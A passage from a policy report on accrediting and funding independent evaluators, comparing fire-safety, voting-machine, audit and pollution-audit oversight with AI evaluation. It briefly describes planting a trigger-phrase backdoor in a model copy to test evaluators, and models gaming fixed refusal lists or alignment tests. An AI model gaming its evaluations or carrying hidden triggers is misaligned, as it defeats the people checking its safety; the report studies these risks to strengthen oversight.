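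UKAS did sometimes find problems. In 2012 it told BRE that it would not renew BRE's accreditation unless BRE controlled its internal audits better. BRE satisfied the assessors at the next visit, but similar problems had returned by 2014. The Inquiry thought UKAS should have made BRE look for an underlying cause. In 2021 a UKAS assessor wrote a critical report on BRE. BRE objected, and UKAS withdrew the report without consulting the assessor. UKAS gets most of its income from the organizations it accredits, and some of them can give up accreditation if they dislike the findings. The client-pays model can therefore cause problems for accreditors as well as evaluators.

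The Inquiry wanted the construction regulator to assess products and issue certificates itself. According to the UK government's *Progress report September 2026* (2026), the government refused because this would create a new conflict of interest inside the regulator. The government's *Construction Products Reform White Paper* (2026) instead proposes that the regulator license every British organization that tests or certifies construction products. At present, only those working under mandatory product standards need official approval, which rests on UKAS's assessment. Under the proposal, UKAS accreditation would be only part of the evidence for a licence.

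The regulator would also review UKAS's performance, and it could insist on assessing a product itself if it had a specific safety concern. The government expects more unannounced and random inspections from UKAS. UKAS says it has already changed its assessments because of the fire, but the government wants better evidence that the changes have worked. In September 2026 ministers were still considering responses to these plans and had not introduced legislation.

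According to the white paper, accreditors don't judge whether construction products are safe, though many people who see "accredited" on a certificate probably assume they do.

### Ciber and the missing test records

The American case went somewhat better. A laboratory company called Ciber had tested most of the country's electronic voting systems. Drew (2007) reported in *U.S. Bars Lab From Testing Electronic Voting* that federal officials temporarily barred Ciber from approving new systems after finding that it was not following its own quality procedures and could not document that it was running every required test.

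The problems came to light in the summer of 2006, when a federal agency, the Election Assistance Commission, began a stricter oversight program. Until then, an association of state election directors had run its own program. The EFF, a digital rights group, noted that the reviews were largely closed to the public and that voting machine makers paid for them.

Here the accreditor did catch the weakness from paperwork. But it couldn't tell from missing records whether Ciber had skipped the tests or merely failed to write them down. To learn whether the machines Ciber had already passed were sound, somebody would have had to test them again.

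In June 2007 the Election Assistance Commission ended Ciber's application for interim accreditation. Its chair, Davidson (2007), explained that the company had not reported a change in key laboratory staff and that assessors had found other faults. Ciber applied again under the full program. A year later the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2008), which assesses laboratories for the commission, recommended Ciber after what it called a comprehensive technical evaluation. The commission announced the accreditation that October, along with plans to observe Ciber's testing on site (*Commission Accredits Fifth Voting System Test Lab*, 2008). Both decisions may have been right, since a laboratory can improve.

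Another laboratory, SysTest, was already accredited when assessors found severe faults in 2008. According to Route Fifty's *Lab certifying voting equipment failed to meet requirements* (2008), these included testing by an unqualified person. The commission also worried that a manufacturer had played an improper part in certifying its own systems. The federal bodies decided to send people to watch SysTest carry out its tests. They could have done this before they had doubts, as UKAS had planned to do at BRE every year from 2011.

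### What inspections did for financial audits

The best evidence that overseeing evaluators can help comes from accounting. The PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of American public companies, inspects each firm's procedures and a selection of its completed audits. Some foreign governments don't let it inspect auditors on their territory, even when those auditors have clients registered with the SEC. Researchers can therefore compare auditors the PCAOB can inspect with similar ones it can't.

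Auditors open to inspection warned more often than those who were not that a client might not survive the coming year. They also reported more serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls, and their clients' accounts showed fewer signs of manipulated profits. The two groups had looked alike before inspections began. The design is fairly strong because governments decided which auditors were open to inspection, so good auditors could not simply volunteer.

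*Real Effects of PCAOB International Inspections* estimates how much inspection results affected auditors' clients, using a difference-in-differences method, which compares how two groups change over time. After an auditor received an inspection report with no deficiencies, its clients raised additional outside capital worth 1.4% of their assets and increased investment by 0.5% of assets. The effects were larger in countries where no local regulator inspected auditors, so investors probably learned something from the reports that they couldn't learn elsewhere.

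All of these measures are indirect. Extra capital shows that investors trusted the inspectors, but not that the inspectors deserved that trust. More warnings about struggling clients could mean that auditors had become more accurate or more nervous. A nervous auditor who casts doubt on a healthy company makes an error much like a wrongful refusal. The drop in signs of manipulated profits makes greater accuracy the more likely explanation, though auditors may also have become more nervous.

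A PCAOB inspector can also compare an audit with detailed standards that the whole profession knows, and AI evaluation has no such standards. So the studies are good evidence for inspecting finished work in a field that agrees on what good work looks like, but weaker evidence for inspecting AI evaluations.

### What an accreditor can check in AI now

Kalkar and colleagues would start with what an accreditor can already verify, including an evaluator's technical skills, its knowledge of the field where the AI system will be used, and its quality procedures. The accreditor would also check the evaluator's physical and computer security and its controls on conflicts of interest. A small firm could submit detailed protocols and conflict-of-interest declarations instead of hiring a compliance team.

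Such checks are worth having because they would catch an AI evaluator with missing records, like Ciber, or an unqualified tester, like SysTest. Security matters even more for AI evaluation than it did for voting machine testing, because a careless evaluator could leak an unreleased model.

They would do much less about a well-run evaluator with a poor test. Suppose an evaluator gives every model the same 1,000 dangerous requests, saves each answer and has a second person check the scores. An accreditor could confirm that the staff are qualified and followed every step. But if developers have seen the list, their models may refuse all 1,000 requests and still help a user who words one differently. The evaluator would then have applied its method correctly without showing that the model is safe.

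Other fields examine the method separately. Kalkar and colleagues point to forensic science, where reviewers look at the evidence that a technique works and the conditions under which it fails. Nuclear regulators compare a computer model's predictions about a reactor with experimental data. The nearest equivalent for AI would be to compare what evaluators found before an AI system's release with what users later managed to do with it.

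Few AI evaluation methods have been through anything similar. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) built a prototype process in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, with interview questions, a scale for rating a system against best practice, and a template for the final report. They tried it on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing, and interviewed experts about it. They found problems specific to each system. This is a sensible start, but two systems are far too few to show how often the process would miss a fault.

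In *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, Shea Brown (2026) of BABL AI argues that AI lacks criteria, meaning an agreed account of what a system must do to count as fair or safe, and of how much testing is enough to show it. Brown thinks reformers are worrying instead about independence, evidence and reporting, where accountants settled most questions long ago in ISAE 3000, a standard for audits of things other than past financial results.

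Brown's evidence comes from the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires independent audits of the largest online platforms. The big accounting firms could handle questions about procedure, such as whether a platform had a process for managing risk. They struggled to assess how the platforms' algorithms behaved, and each firm had to write its own criteria. Brown, whose firm had lobbied for the audit framework, thinks the framework succeeded but the criteria failed. An accreditor that looked only at the framework would have approved firms that were not ready for the technical part of the audits.

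### Testing the evaluators

An accreditor that can't judge an evaluator's method directly can still check whether the evaluator gets the right answer, by setting a proficiency test, a problem whose answer is already known to whoever sets it. Kalkar and colleagues borrow the idea from forensic laboratories and suggest mixing test cases into ordinary work where possible, so that evaluators can't tell which cases are real. The test organizer would follow ISO/IEC 17043, the international standard for proficiency testing.

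For AI, a testing body could make two copies of an ordinary model and train one to give dangerous help when a user mentions a particular phrase. A cooperating developer would then submit one of the copies to an evaluator as if it were a normal product. The unaltered copies are as important as the altered ones, because an evaluator that failed every model would catch every planted fault. The test could measure how often evaluators pass altered models and how often they wrongly refuse unaltered ones, a mistake that is rarely discovered in ordinary work.

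The test needs a fair number of cases. If a good evaluator finds 90% of planted faults and a weak one finds 60%, and each must catch at least four of five faulty models, the good one passes 92% of the time and the weak one 34%. With 20 faulty models and a pass mark of 16, the figures are 96% and 5%. But 20 thorough evaluations of a large model would be expensive, and the accreditor would also need unaltered models.

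Keeping the tests blind would also be difficult. Very few companies build frontier models, so an unusual request might reveal the test. The testing body can also plant only the faults it thinks of. Kalkar and colleagues note that many evaluators share training, social circles and ideas about risk with developers' staff. If the test designers come from the same circles, every evaluator could pass while overlooking the same danger.

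Their second proposal is closer to what the PCAOB does. The accreditor would re-examine some of each evaluator's past work, choosing a mix of random cases, high-stakes cases and cases that drew credible complaints. It would accept the work, accept it with corrections, or find it materially deficient. An evaluator whose conclusion was unsupported would have to redo the analysis or run more tests at its own expense. Serious or repeated failures would stop it from taking new assignments and put its designation under review.

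The randomly selected cases matter most because people may never complain about a lenient evaluation. The developer is happy with it, and outsiders can't see the details. Random selection would also catch some refusals that a small developer lacked the money or energy to dispute.

However, a reviewer who only reads the file could repeat UKAS's 2017 mistake, when the BBA's file seemed to support the certificate. Rerunning at least some of the tests would be safer. To make this possible, the developer or evaluator must keep the exact version of the model, its settings and the tools connected to it, because a later version could give a different result even if the original test was done properly.

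Kalkar and colleagues also propose accrediting evaluators for named kinds of work, so an evaluator good at assessing classroom AI tutors would not automatically be accredited to judge a model's hacking ability. If several specialists shared a job, one lead organization would remain accountable.

This is better than a general licence, but the categories only help if the accreditor examines each one. UKAS had divided the BBA's work into 13 product types and was supposed to assess each type separately. It may have treated one assessment as enough for all 13, although the Inquiry found no evidence that it did and said this would have been unsatisfactory anyway. Narrow categories also cost more to run, and a new kind of danger may not fit any of them.

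### ISO/IEC 42006, Singapore and the United Kingdom

The main international standard for AI certifiers, ISO/IEC 42006, came out in 2025. It sets requirements for organizations that audit and certify AI management systems, usually against a companion standard, ISO/IEC 42001. An accreditor can use it to decide whether a certifier is competent to examine a developer's policies, responsibilities and risk procedures, but not whether the certifier can test a model.

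Singapore is attempting the harder task of accrediting the testers themselves. GovInsider's *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms* (2026) reported that the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit under the government's media and technology authority, planned to launch its AI Tester Accreditation Programme in the third quarter of 2026. The program would list private firms that have proven they can do technical testing for AI risks and help them meet potential customers.

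It grew out of a trial scheme that had tested 30 AI applications in 14 sectors since February 2025. The foundation used that experience to work out what to test and how, which is a better basis for accreditation than writing criteria from scratch. The trial averaged only about two applications per sector, though. That may be enough to recognize general testing skill, but probably not to say what a good evaluation looks like in medicine or banking.

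The British government has so far concentrated on building up a profession. It published its Trusted Third-Party AI Assurance Roadmap in September 2025, with £11 million for an innovation fund. According to Brown, the government also brought together interested organizations to lay the profession's foundations, including a code of ethics and a skills framework. A future accreditor could assess people against the skills framework, but evidence that particular test methods work would have to come from elsewhere, perhaps from projects that the fund supports.

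### Would early accreditation fix weak methods in place?

Accrediting evaluators now could make today's methods hard to replace. Evaluators would buy tools and train staff to meet the accreditor's criteria, and developers would learn to pass the tests. Both would then have reasons to resist switching to better methods. Kalkar and colleagues themselves worry that evaluation could shrink to a checklist with little science behind it.

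British fire safety shows how long an inadequate test can stay in use. For decades, official guidance used a rating called Class 0, based on small-scale tests, as its main standard for the outside walls of buildings. BRE recognized after a tower block fire in 1991 that such tests couldn't properly show how cladding would behave. In 1999 a parliamentary committee told the government not to wait for a fatal fire before acting. Class 0 stayed in the guidance until after Grenfell, and the BBA's certificate for the panels relied on it. A certifier that applied Class 0 perfectly in 2017 would still have relied on tests that BRE had known for 26 years to be inadequate.

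Supporters of early accreditation can answer that developers will hire evaluators anyway, since the White House's deadline for finding external auditors will arrive before AI testing methods are mature. Even basic checks on staff, security and conflicts of interest would be better than none.

Kalkar and colleagues therefore propose accreditation in stages. At first, the accreditor would require only what it can verify, and evaluators would have to disclose when no reliable method exists for a question. A standards body would separate the criteria that evaluators can already measure from those they can't. As researchers validated new methods, evaluators would have to use them to stay accredited. This is the best available answer to the objection because it avoids presenting a weak test as a proven one.

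But introducing a better method doesn't guarantee that the worse one will be dropped. When Britain introduced a large-scale fire test for cladding, the government offered it as an alternative and kept Class 0 as the primary standard, so manufacturers could keep using the easier test. Staged accreditation could fail in the same way if the accreditor adds new methods without ever withdrawing the old ones.

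The Election Assistance Commission avoided this with its interim program for voting laboratories. Laboratories with interim accreditation could test machines only against the 2002 standards. The commission closed the program in February 2007, once the full program was running, and set December 2007 as the end date for testing to those standards. An AI accreditor could likewise approve each method for a fixed period, perhaps 18 months, and renew the approval only if someone produced fresh evidence that the method still worked. Evaluators would have to requalify more often, which large firms could afford more easily than small ones.

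## Does choosing and paying the evaluator bias its findings?

A competent evaluator can still bias its findings to keep a client. PIP and Grenfell don't show how often this happens. The best evidence comes from an experiment on factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat, in which researchers stopped half the factories from choosing and paying their own auditors.

### The Gujarat experiment

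Since 1996, highly polluting plants in Gujarat have had to submit a yearly environmental audit to the state regulator. The plant hires and pays the auditor, who visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and reports the readings. On paper, the system had several of the protections now proposed for AI. The regulator recertified each audit team every two years and required its members to have relevant degrees. An audit firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose its certification for filing inaccurate reports.

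*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that regulators, auditors and plants all considered the audits unreliable. A plant could buy a report for as little as $200, but the visits and laboratory work for a typical textile plant cost about $800, so many auditors were presumably making up at least some of the readings.

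The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers randomly placed 233 of them in a reformed system for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 in the old one. The reformed system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the work and a modest profit. Plants in the old system reported paying about $480 on average.
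- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks. The study calls these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received about $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

To score accuracy, the researchers subtracted the back-check reading from the auditor's reading for each pollutant, divided the result by the normal spread of back-check readings, and averaged across pollutants. A perfect match scored zero, so auditors gained nothing by inventing violations. (Because the formula averaged positive and negative errors, an auditor who overstated one pollutant and understated another could still have scored well. A future scheme could avoid this by counting the size of each error.)

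The researchers also back-checked some plants in the old system, without warning the auditors that this might happen. The auditors had reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit for airborne particles, but the back-checks found that only 41% did. Almost three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, presumably because a narrow pass attracts little attention. Across all pollutants, auditors in the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant.

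In the reformed system, false reports of compliance were about 80% less common. Suspiciously many particle readings remained just under the limit, so some auditors were still cheating. There was no sign that auditors had become too harsh overall, since on average they still reported slightly less pollution than the back-checks found, although that average doesn't rule out some false reports of violations.

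Some audit firms worked in both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 firms active in the second year. The same firm reported more violations at plants in the reformed system than at plants that had hired it. So the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. An accreditor would have struggled to identify trustworthy firms, because how truthfully a firm reported depended on the terms it worked under.

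About six months after the last audits, average plant pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group. This estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The improvement came mainly from lower water pollution at the worst plants, while the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed.

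The way the regulator penalized plants probably explains this pattern. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities over 70% of the time. For readings less than 1.5 times the limit, it did so under 10% of the time. The auditors had no power to close a plant, which is encouraging for people who want AI evaluators to report without a veto. But the plants that cleaned up were those likely to be penalized by someone other than the auditor after an honest report.

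### Which reform made the difference

The experiment can't show how much each reform contributed, because every plant in the reformed group got the whole package. The sample was too small to test the parts separately, and Duflo and colleagues doubted that some of them would work alone. If plants had kept choosing their auditors, they could still have picked lenient ones, even with a flat fee paid from a central fund. Without back-checks, auditors might have kept the higher pay without improving their work, or passed it back to the plants as a kickback. Back-checks without assignment would have left auditors with a reason to be known for leniency. An assigned auditor on a $200 fee couldn't have afforded the laboratory work.

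Reported pollution in the reformed group had been falling, but jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations just as accuracy pay began. This suggests that the pay helped, though the researchers did not randomly choose who received it. Back-checks may also have helped. Audit firms that had recently had one also reported more accurately at plants in the old system, perhaps because they realized that someone might check there too.

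The Gujarat trial therefore supports assignment combined with adequate central funding, repeated tests and, probably, rewards for accuracy. Supporters of assignment for AI can't cite it as proof that assignment works by itself. Kalkar and colleagues' fund would include most of these measures, while California's ban on results-based pay covers only a small part of them.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated that the reforms cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300, mostly from less pollution. AI back-checks would cost far more, because a thorough evaluation of a frontier model takes weeks of expert work. They would also be harder to interpret, because AI evaluators have no shared method like the one for measuring a chimney's emissions. Until they have one, evaluators probably could not be paid for accuracy, except in tests with planted faults.

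The experiment also lasted only two years. In a permanent system, the people doing the back-checks might start to collude with the auditors.

### Garages, supplier factories and bonds

Evidence from other industries is weaker but supports the same conclusion. In New York State, drivers choose the garage that tests their car's emissions. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied 28 million tests at more than 11,000 garages. Garages with more competitors nearby passed cars at considerably higher rates, and they were more likely to lose a customer whose car they failed.

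This supports the worry that rival AI evaluators would compete on how easy they are to pass. Nobody assigned garages to neighborhoods at random, so some of the difference might come from differences in the cars. But the lost customers are harder to explain that way, and losing customers gives a garage a reason to be lenient.

*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) examined nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at factories that supply global companies. Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit, when the same auditor had visited before, or when the team had less training or experience. Brands may have been more willing to pay for audits at factories they already distrusted, in which case who paid would explain less of the difference. The finding on repeat visits supports rotating individual auditors, whoever pays them.

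Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study in which Strobl and Xia compared credit ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. Different rating methods would not easily explain this pattern, though they could explain a constant difference between the agencies.

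### When reputation keeps evaluators honest

Defenders of the client-pays model reply that if an evaluator keeps passing bad systems, people will stop trusting its reports and developers will have no reason to buy them. There was some evidence of this even in Gujarat, where auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more.

But plants could also look for an auditor with a reputation for leniency. The kind of reputation that earns an auditor more business depends on why the client wants the report. A plant that only needs to satisfy the regulator would prefer a lenient auditor, while a developer that wants to convince a hospital its product is safe needs an evaluator the hospital trusts. Reputation should therefore be a better check on bias in voluntary evaluations that customers read than in audits a developer buys to comply with a law, such as the yearly audit in Illinois.

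Readers also have to discover the evaluator's errors soon enough for it to lose business over them. The evaluator must expect to operate for years, and no single client should be so valuable that keeping it is worth damaging the evaluator's reputation. Duflo and colleagues think a market with only a few auditors gives better incentives, because each has more to lose. They add that recent American history shows this isn't enough without regulatory oversight.

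Frontier AI meets these conditions poorly. Few readers can judge an evaluation, and a missed danger may never become public. There are also so few leading developers that losing one as a client could cost a specialist evaluator much of its income. But the small community of AI safety researchers reads evaluation reports closely, and an evaluator funded by donations needs that community's respect more than any developer's fee.

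### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, under public and political pressure, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give independent evaluators "employee-like" access inside their companies, as Kalkar and colleagues describe. These embedded evaluators are meant to observe models during training, follow decisions about how to build and release them, and talk to staff. That should make it harder for the companies to show them a prepared set of documents like PIP's.

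Anthropic's first partner was the consulting firm Accenture. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will attack models to find weaknesses, test their safeguards and assess their alignment (whether they pursue the goals their developers intend). Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this kind of work. Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

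Anthropic chose Accenture and pays it. Stanciuc (2026) noted in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic itself said pooled or government funding would be better. Saying so is to Anthropic's credit, but it doesn't change Accenture's incentives in the meantime. Accenture is big enough to survive losing one client, which a small evaluator might not be, but the people who run its new evaluation business would have much more to lose than the firm as a whole. Accenture also helps companies and governments deploy AI, so a report that frightened customers away from leading models could hurt its other work.

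In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) named two more evaluators, SecureBio and METR, a nonprofit that assesses frontier models. Under its criteria for independence, an evaluator should not hold equity in the company it evaluates or depend on it financially or operationally. Operational independence is hard for any embedded evaluator to achieve, because it can't do the work without the developer's permission.

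### METR's assessment and the redacted evidence

METR depends on developers even when they don't pay it. It took no payment from Anthropic for its November 2026 assessment, though it used Anthropic's models for free, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). In August, METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, so it could financially afford to lose a developer's goodwill, but it would lose access to that developer's unpublished evidence.

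METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing, staffing and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. They guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

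According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the published version and used that right to remove most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its overall conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had redacted material, and tell readers whether its findings depended on that material.

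This is a plausible reason, and people worried about a race between developers may well agree with it. But the same right would let a less scrupulous developer remove evidence because it was embarrassing, and readers couldn't tell why it was removed. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another evaluator might have read it differently, and outsiders can't check. Redaction can also hurt a developer that the evaluator has judged unfairly, because the developer may have to reveal its secrets to rebut the report.

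So far, the need for access does not seem to have made METR timid. In May, METR (2026) published a review finding that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other things, it criticized a staff survey for its small sample and framing. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

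METR's access also let it see information that outsiders would have missed. Anthropic's public report in August said AI had "not yet" doubled its research speed. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below a factor of two and called it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97.

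Anthropic gave METR employee-like access after the critical review in May, so the criticism did not end their relationship. This is reassuring about one company and one evaluator, but a developer can still punish critics by no longer inviting them. Kalkar and colleagues report that developers have given evaluators very little time and restricted what they can learn about models. They also warn that disputes over publishing findings already threaten the independence of embedded evaluation.

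*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that developers usually grant access through individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Those terms can give a developer substantial influence over an assessment's timing, scope and publication. Even an honest report can then be misleading, because the evaluator had too little time or no access to the relevant model.

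The Gujarat experiment can't show how serious this problem is. The audit rules there prescribed the report's format and required auditors to send their readings to the regulator as well as the plant. The researchers changed who chose and paid the auditor, but the plant had no right to remove readings from the report under either system. A fund that paid AI evaluators but left developers in control of access would be a weaker reform than the one in Gujarat.

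Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the evidence itself should be public because there are no settled methods for measuring the risk that humans lose control of AI. For example, good scores on an alignment test may mean only that training taught a model to game the test. An AI evaluator's conclusion depends much more on judgment than the result of testing a kettle does, so other experts need to see the evidence to challenge it. Cotra's argument is persuasive for most test results but weaker for details that would help attackers or let other developers catch up.

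### What the proposed safeguards would change

The simplest safeguards ban particular financial ties. An evaluator that owns shares in a developer, or takes a percentage of its revenue, gains whenever the developer does well. Anthropic's rule against equity is easy to apply and check, and it should cover revenue shares too. But it would not address an evaluator's wish to be hired again, which was enough to corrupt the audits in Gujarat.

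Selling advice creates a different conflict, since an evaluator may earn more from consulting than from the evaluation. In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank acts restrict the other services that auditors and rating agencies can sell to the companies they assess. A similar rule for AI could ban separate paid projects for the same developer, but it should let evaluators explain what went wrong and how to fix it, as Gujarat's auditors had to do in every report. The ban would not cover Accenture's work helping other companies adopt AI.

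Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods for people who move between developers and evaluators, in either direction. These would stop an evaluator from going easy on a company it hopes to join next month. They would also shrink an already small pool of experts, so a ban on working on a former employer's models may be more practical than a ban on evaluating at all. (Several contributors to *Frontier AI Auditing* work for evaluators, including METR, and would have to live with such rules.)

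The same proposal would require evaluators to disclose their financial relationships. AEF-1, a standard from a group of evaluation organizations called the AI Evaluator Forum, also sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency. Disclosure works best when readers learn something new from it. Everyone in Gujarat knew that the plants paid the auditors, and the audits were still unreliable. METR's statement about the redactions was much more useful because outsiders couldn't otherwise have known how much evidence was missing. Evaluators should disclose deadlines, refused requests and the developer's right to edit the report as carefully as they disclose fees.

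Brundage and colleagues also want standard terms of engagement, so that a developer can't shop for the evaluator that accepts the weakest contract. Developers could correct factual errors but not control the conclusions. The public might get a redacted report, while the company's board and, in some cases, a regulator would get the full one.

The best available answer to the redaction problem is probably to give a regulator the full report, as the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have required. Someone without a commercial interest could then check whether the developer had removed trade secrets or unfavorable findings. The report can only cover what the evaluator was able to see, so the law would also have to guarantee enough access and time. And if the government wanted a risky model released, its officials might also have reasons to keep unfavorable findings confidential.

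## What approval costs small developers in money and time

An honest evaluator can still keep a safe product off the market if it is too busy to examine the product. A large company can usually afford to wait, but a small one may run out of money before it gets a decision. Many medical device makers faced this problem after the EU tightened its rules in 2017 following the PIP fraud.

### Medical devices after 2017

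The Medical Device Regulation made every notified body apply for designation again. The EU had roughly 80 notified bodies for medical devices around the time of the PIP scandal and fewer than 60 by 2017. When the new rules took effect in May 2021, only about 20 had qualified. They had to assess new devices and reassess those already on sale.

The European Commission paid for regular surveys of notified bodies, most recently the Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026). It counts only 1,990 certificates under the new rules by October 2022. More than 17,000 old certificates were due to expire by the end of 2024, according to BioWorld's *Survey of EU notified bodies shows backlog of device applications still growing* (2022). Notified bodies had been issuing about 150 new certificates a month, so replacing 17,000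 at that pace would have taken about nine years. (This is a rough comparison, because one new certificate doesn't always replace one old one.)

The EU avoided mass withdrawals by changing the law. In March 2023 it moved the deadline to the end of 2027 for the riskiest devices and the end of 2028 for most others, if manufacturers applied by May 2024. Applications rose by 5,563 between February and June 2024, the largest increase between any two surveys.

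Capacity has since recovered. By February 2026 there were 52 notified bodies, which had received 32,898 applications and issued 18,010 certificates. The applications include 9,724 requests to change existing certificates, as well as cases that ended in refusal or withdrawal, so the difference between the two totals is not a backlog. Figures in *Medical Device Survey 2025* (Team-NB, 2026), published by the notified bodies' trade association, imply that its members issued about 4,800 certificates in 2024 and 4,300 in 2025. *Team NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates* (Eglovitch, 2026) reported that notified bodies had cut staff because they had less work. If many manufacturers leave their remaining paperwork until just before the 2027 and 2028 deadlines, notified bodies may have too few staff to handle it.

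Assessments are still slow. Of the notified bodies that had issued a certificate covering both a manufacturer's quality system and a product, 51% reported that it took 13 to 18 months, and another 41% reported that it took longer. Those times are counted from when the manufacturer and the notified body sign a contract, and in 1,325 cases they signed more than six months after the application.

Notified bodies had refused only 989 applications by then, and a lack of resources accounted for 30 of the 524 reasons they gave. A notified body without enough staff rarely refuses an application for that reason. It makes the applicant wait instead, and nobody counts the firms that gave up waiting.

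Manufacturers cause some of the delay. Of the 52 notified bodies, 38 said that half or fewer of their submissions were complete. IPN's *New EC survey reveals slow progress in MDR and IVDR certifications* reports that manufacturers had the file for 58% of the process on average, and notified bodies for 42%. These figures come from notified bodies, which have an incentive to blame applicants, but they are plausible. A small firm without a regulatory department is more likely to send an incomplete file, so complicated rules can slow it down even when there are plenty of evaluators.

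Notified bodies must publish their standard fees and commonly charge a few hundred euros an hour. At €300 an hour, a 200-hour review costs €60,000, whether millions of people will use the device or only a few hundred children with a rare heart defect. A manufacturer may sensibly drop the device for children even if it is sure to pass.

The evidence on withdrawn devices comes mainly from manufacturers. In a 2022 survey by their trade association, MedTech Europe, more than half of the respondents planned to reduce their product range. These companies wanted looser rules, and some may not have carried out their plans. Makers may also have been unable to show that some of the devices were safe. The survey is reasonable evidence that the rules discouraged manufacturers, but it doesn't show how many good devices patients lost.

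In December 2025 the Commission proposed to revise the regulation. Certificates would no longer expire automatically after five years, and notified bodies would review them periodically instead. The smallest manufacturers would pay lower fees, and notified bodies would have deadlines for their decisions. The proposal went to the European Parliament and the Council, which must both agree before it becomes law. Fewer renewals should free staff to work on new devices, but they would also give notified bodies fewer chances to notice that an old device has become unsafe.

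### The queue to validate encryption

US federal agencies that encrypt sensitive data need products whose cryptographic module, the component that does the encrypting, has been validated under a standard called FIPS 140. An accredited private laboratory tests the module, and then a program run by NIST and its Canadian counterpart reviews the laboratory's report. A company can choose its laboratory, but every report goes to the same program.

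Those reviewers fell far behind. According to Corsec's *Resolution on the CMVP's FIPS 140 Queue*, the wait under the newest version of the standard rose from 647 to 728 days in the months before May 2024, when the program announced interim validations to shorten it. Lawlor (2025), in a conference presentation, estimated that the program had about 15 people for 236 modules. It had issued seven validations in August and September 2025, and at that rate clearing the list would have taken more than five years.

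Two modules submitted for FIPS 140 validation spent most of the process waiting for review to begin. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* for an Amazon module shows 329 days of waiting and 48 days of review and corrections. For an Intel module, sec-certs recorded 250 days of waiting and 91 days of work.

The program planned to eliminate the queue by mid-2026, partly through quicker, more focused reviews of simpler modules, and the queue is now nearly gone. NIST's *Modules In Process List* for 30 November 2026 has 181 modules, but only 13 of the named ones were waiting for a review to begin, nine of them since late October or November. About 50 were back with the laboratories, which had comments to answer. Archer (2026), in *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP*, explained that the software company SafeLogic had submitted a module on 19 May and hoped for validation by the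 end of the year. The module had reached the comment stage by mid-November.

So a government can shorten a very long queue in about a year. Nobody has shown yet whether the quicker reviews miss more mistakes.

NIST charges $16,000 to $19,000 to review a new module, up from $8,000 to $10,000 in 2021. The fee depends on the module's security level, not the company's size. ABI Research's *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs* estimates that the whole process, including the laboratory and consultants, can easily cost more than $200,000. Even if NIST waived its fee for small companies, they would still pay about nine tenths of that.

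### The disputed shortage of defense assessors

The Department of War's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) program was going to require many contractors that hold sensitive information to pass an assessment by an accredited firm, starting on 10 November 2026. The department suspended that phase on 13 July and complained of prohibitive costs and "severe shortages in third-party assessment capacity" (MeriTalk). The Small Business Administration warned that more than 120,000 small firms would have had to rely on about 100 approved assessors (SBA, 2026).

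There may not have been a shortage of assessors. Summit 7's *Are There Really Too Few CMMC Assessors* (2026) points out that an assessment firm can field several teams. It estimates that assessors could have completed 433 assessments in July, assuming that only half of the possible teams were working and that each finished two a month. Assessors awarded 207 certificates that month. Summit 7 thinks that most contractors weren't ready for an assessment.

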